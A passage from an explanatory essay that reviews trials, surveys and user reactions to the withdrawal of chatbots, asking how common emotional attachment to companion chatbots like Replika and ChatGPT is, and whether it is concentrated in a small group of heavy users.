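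The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot, and the results don't fit a simple version of the weak claim. Although a voice is a strong social cue, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice became less dependent than those who typed, by about 0.1 points. People assigned personal topics also became less dependent than those who could discuss anything. However, these comparisons adjust for time spent, which was longer with voice (about 6 minutes a day, against 4 with text), so they lose part of the benefit of random assignment.

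| Trial | People | Use | Loneliness or social health | Attachment or habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 10 minutes a day, 21 days | No overall effect compared with word games | Word games more habit-forming |
| UBC | 296 | Daily, 2 weeks | No better than a journal; texting a person helped | Fewer continued than with a human partner |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 of 2,539 | 5 minutes a day, 28 days | Slight fall, but no group without a chatbot | Low dependence on average, higher in heavy users |
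| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, of whom 89% finished | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, 4 weeks | No detectable benefit | More distress with warmer versions |

Two of these trials checked whether participants continued after they were no longer required to. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study, word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. At UBC, students paired with a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot, then those with the journal. Neither result suggests that a few weeks with a companion chatbot usually creates a strong habit. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do might respond differently.

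Longer-term observational research is less reassuring, though it can't establish causes. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year about their chatbot use and loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that the relationship between the two was reciprocal, which suggests a feedback loop. But he cautioned against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

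### Committed users and withdrawn chatbots

The clearest accounts of strong attachment come from people who chose their chatbot. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 users of Replika or ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Some described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. They valued its humanlike replies, but also its constant availability and endless tolerance, which no friend could match. People can therefore become attached to a machine without treating it as a person.

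A small experiment in Singapore found a similar result. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) had 52 students talk to ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for another five. The students found ChatGPT more empathic and lifelike after the chats than after the journaling, but no more human-like. The researchers took no measurements before the study began and lost 34 of the 86 students recruited, so the result is only suggestive.

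The most direct evidence of distress comes from users' reactions when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. In 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and some users described the change as losing a partner. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company temporarily restored it and tried to make its newer model, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier", as Manoli and colleagues recount. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users protested again.

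A single person grieving for a chatbot shows that strong attachment occurs, but even a thousand cases don't show how common it is unless we also know how many users didn't grieve. People also protest the loss of a chatbot for different reasons. Some may miss a confidant, and others a writing style or a tool that suited their work. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to ask users what they had lost and compare their reactions with those of people who lost an equally useful product that nobody talks to.

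Self-selection makes it even harder to estimate how common attachment is. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for users of each chatbot, and required more than three hours of use a week, nearly five times the average use in Fang's trial. This sample suits a study of how heavy users experience their chatbots, but it provides little evidence about typical users.

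A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's users are strongly attached to it, and that they are 50 times as likely as other users to join a forum about it. They would make up about 20% of the forum. If they were also five times as likely as other members to answer a survey posted there, they would make up about 56% of the respondents. A researcher could conclude that most users are strongly attached when only one in 200 is.

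### A general response or a concentrated one

Average results from trials can't settle this question either. If separation distress is 6 points higher on average, everyone might have felt 6 points more distressed, or a tenth of participants might have felt 60 points more distressed and the rest no different. The first would be a general human response to warm machines, and the second would be a serious problem for a minority.

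There is some evidence that mild attachment is widespread. Kirk's participants resembled the British population, and they averaged between 42 and 50 out of 100 on separation distress, reliance and feeling understood. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kleinert's students, who had no particular interest in companion chatbots, felt closer to a supposed AI after 15 minutes.

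Strong attachment seems to be concentrated in a much smaller group of people. After a week of using ChatGPT, Fang's participants averaged 1.45 on a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Dependence at the end was higher among those who had used companion chatbots before the trial, trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend, though trust and a sense of friendship could be results of dependence as well as causes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) examined real conversations and found few emotional cues in most of them, but a small number of users showed such cues in a large share of their chats. Most users' behaviour did not change significantly during the period studied, though a small group shifted towards either more or less emotional use.

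The different measures explain part of the contrast. Feeling a little sad when a conversation ends is a much weaker response than craving the next one, which is closer to what Fang's scale measured. The evidence therefore fits a mild response in many people and strong dependence in a few. It doesn't show whether those few were already prone to dependence or became dependent through months of heavy use, because the trials lasted four weeks at most and the studies of committed users began after the attachment had formed.
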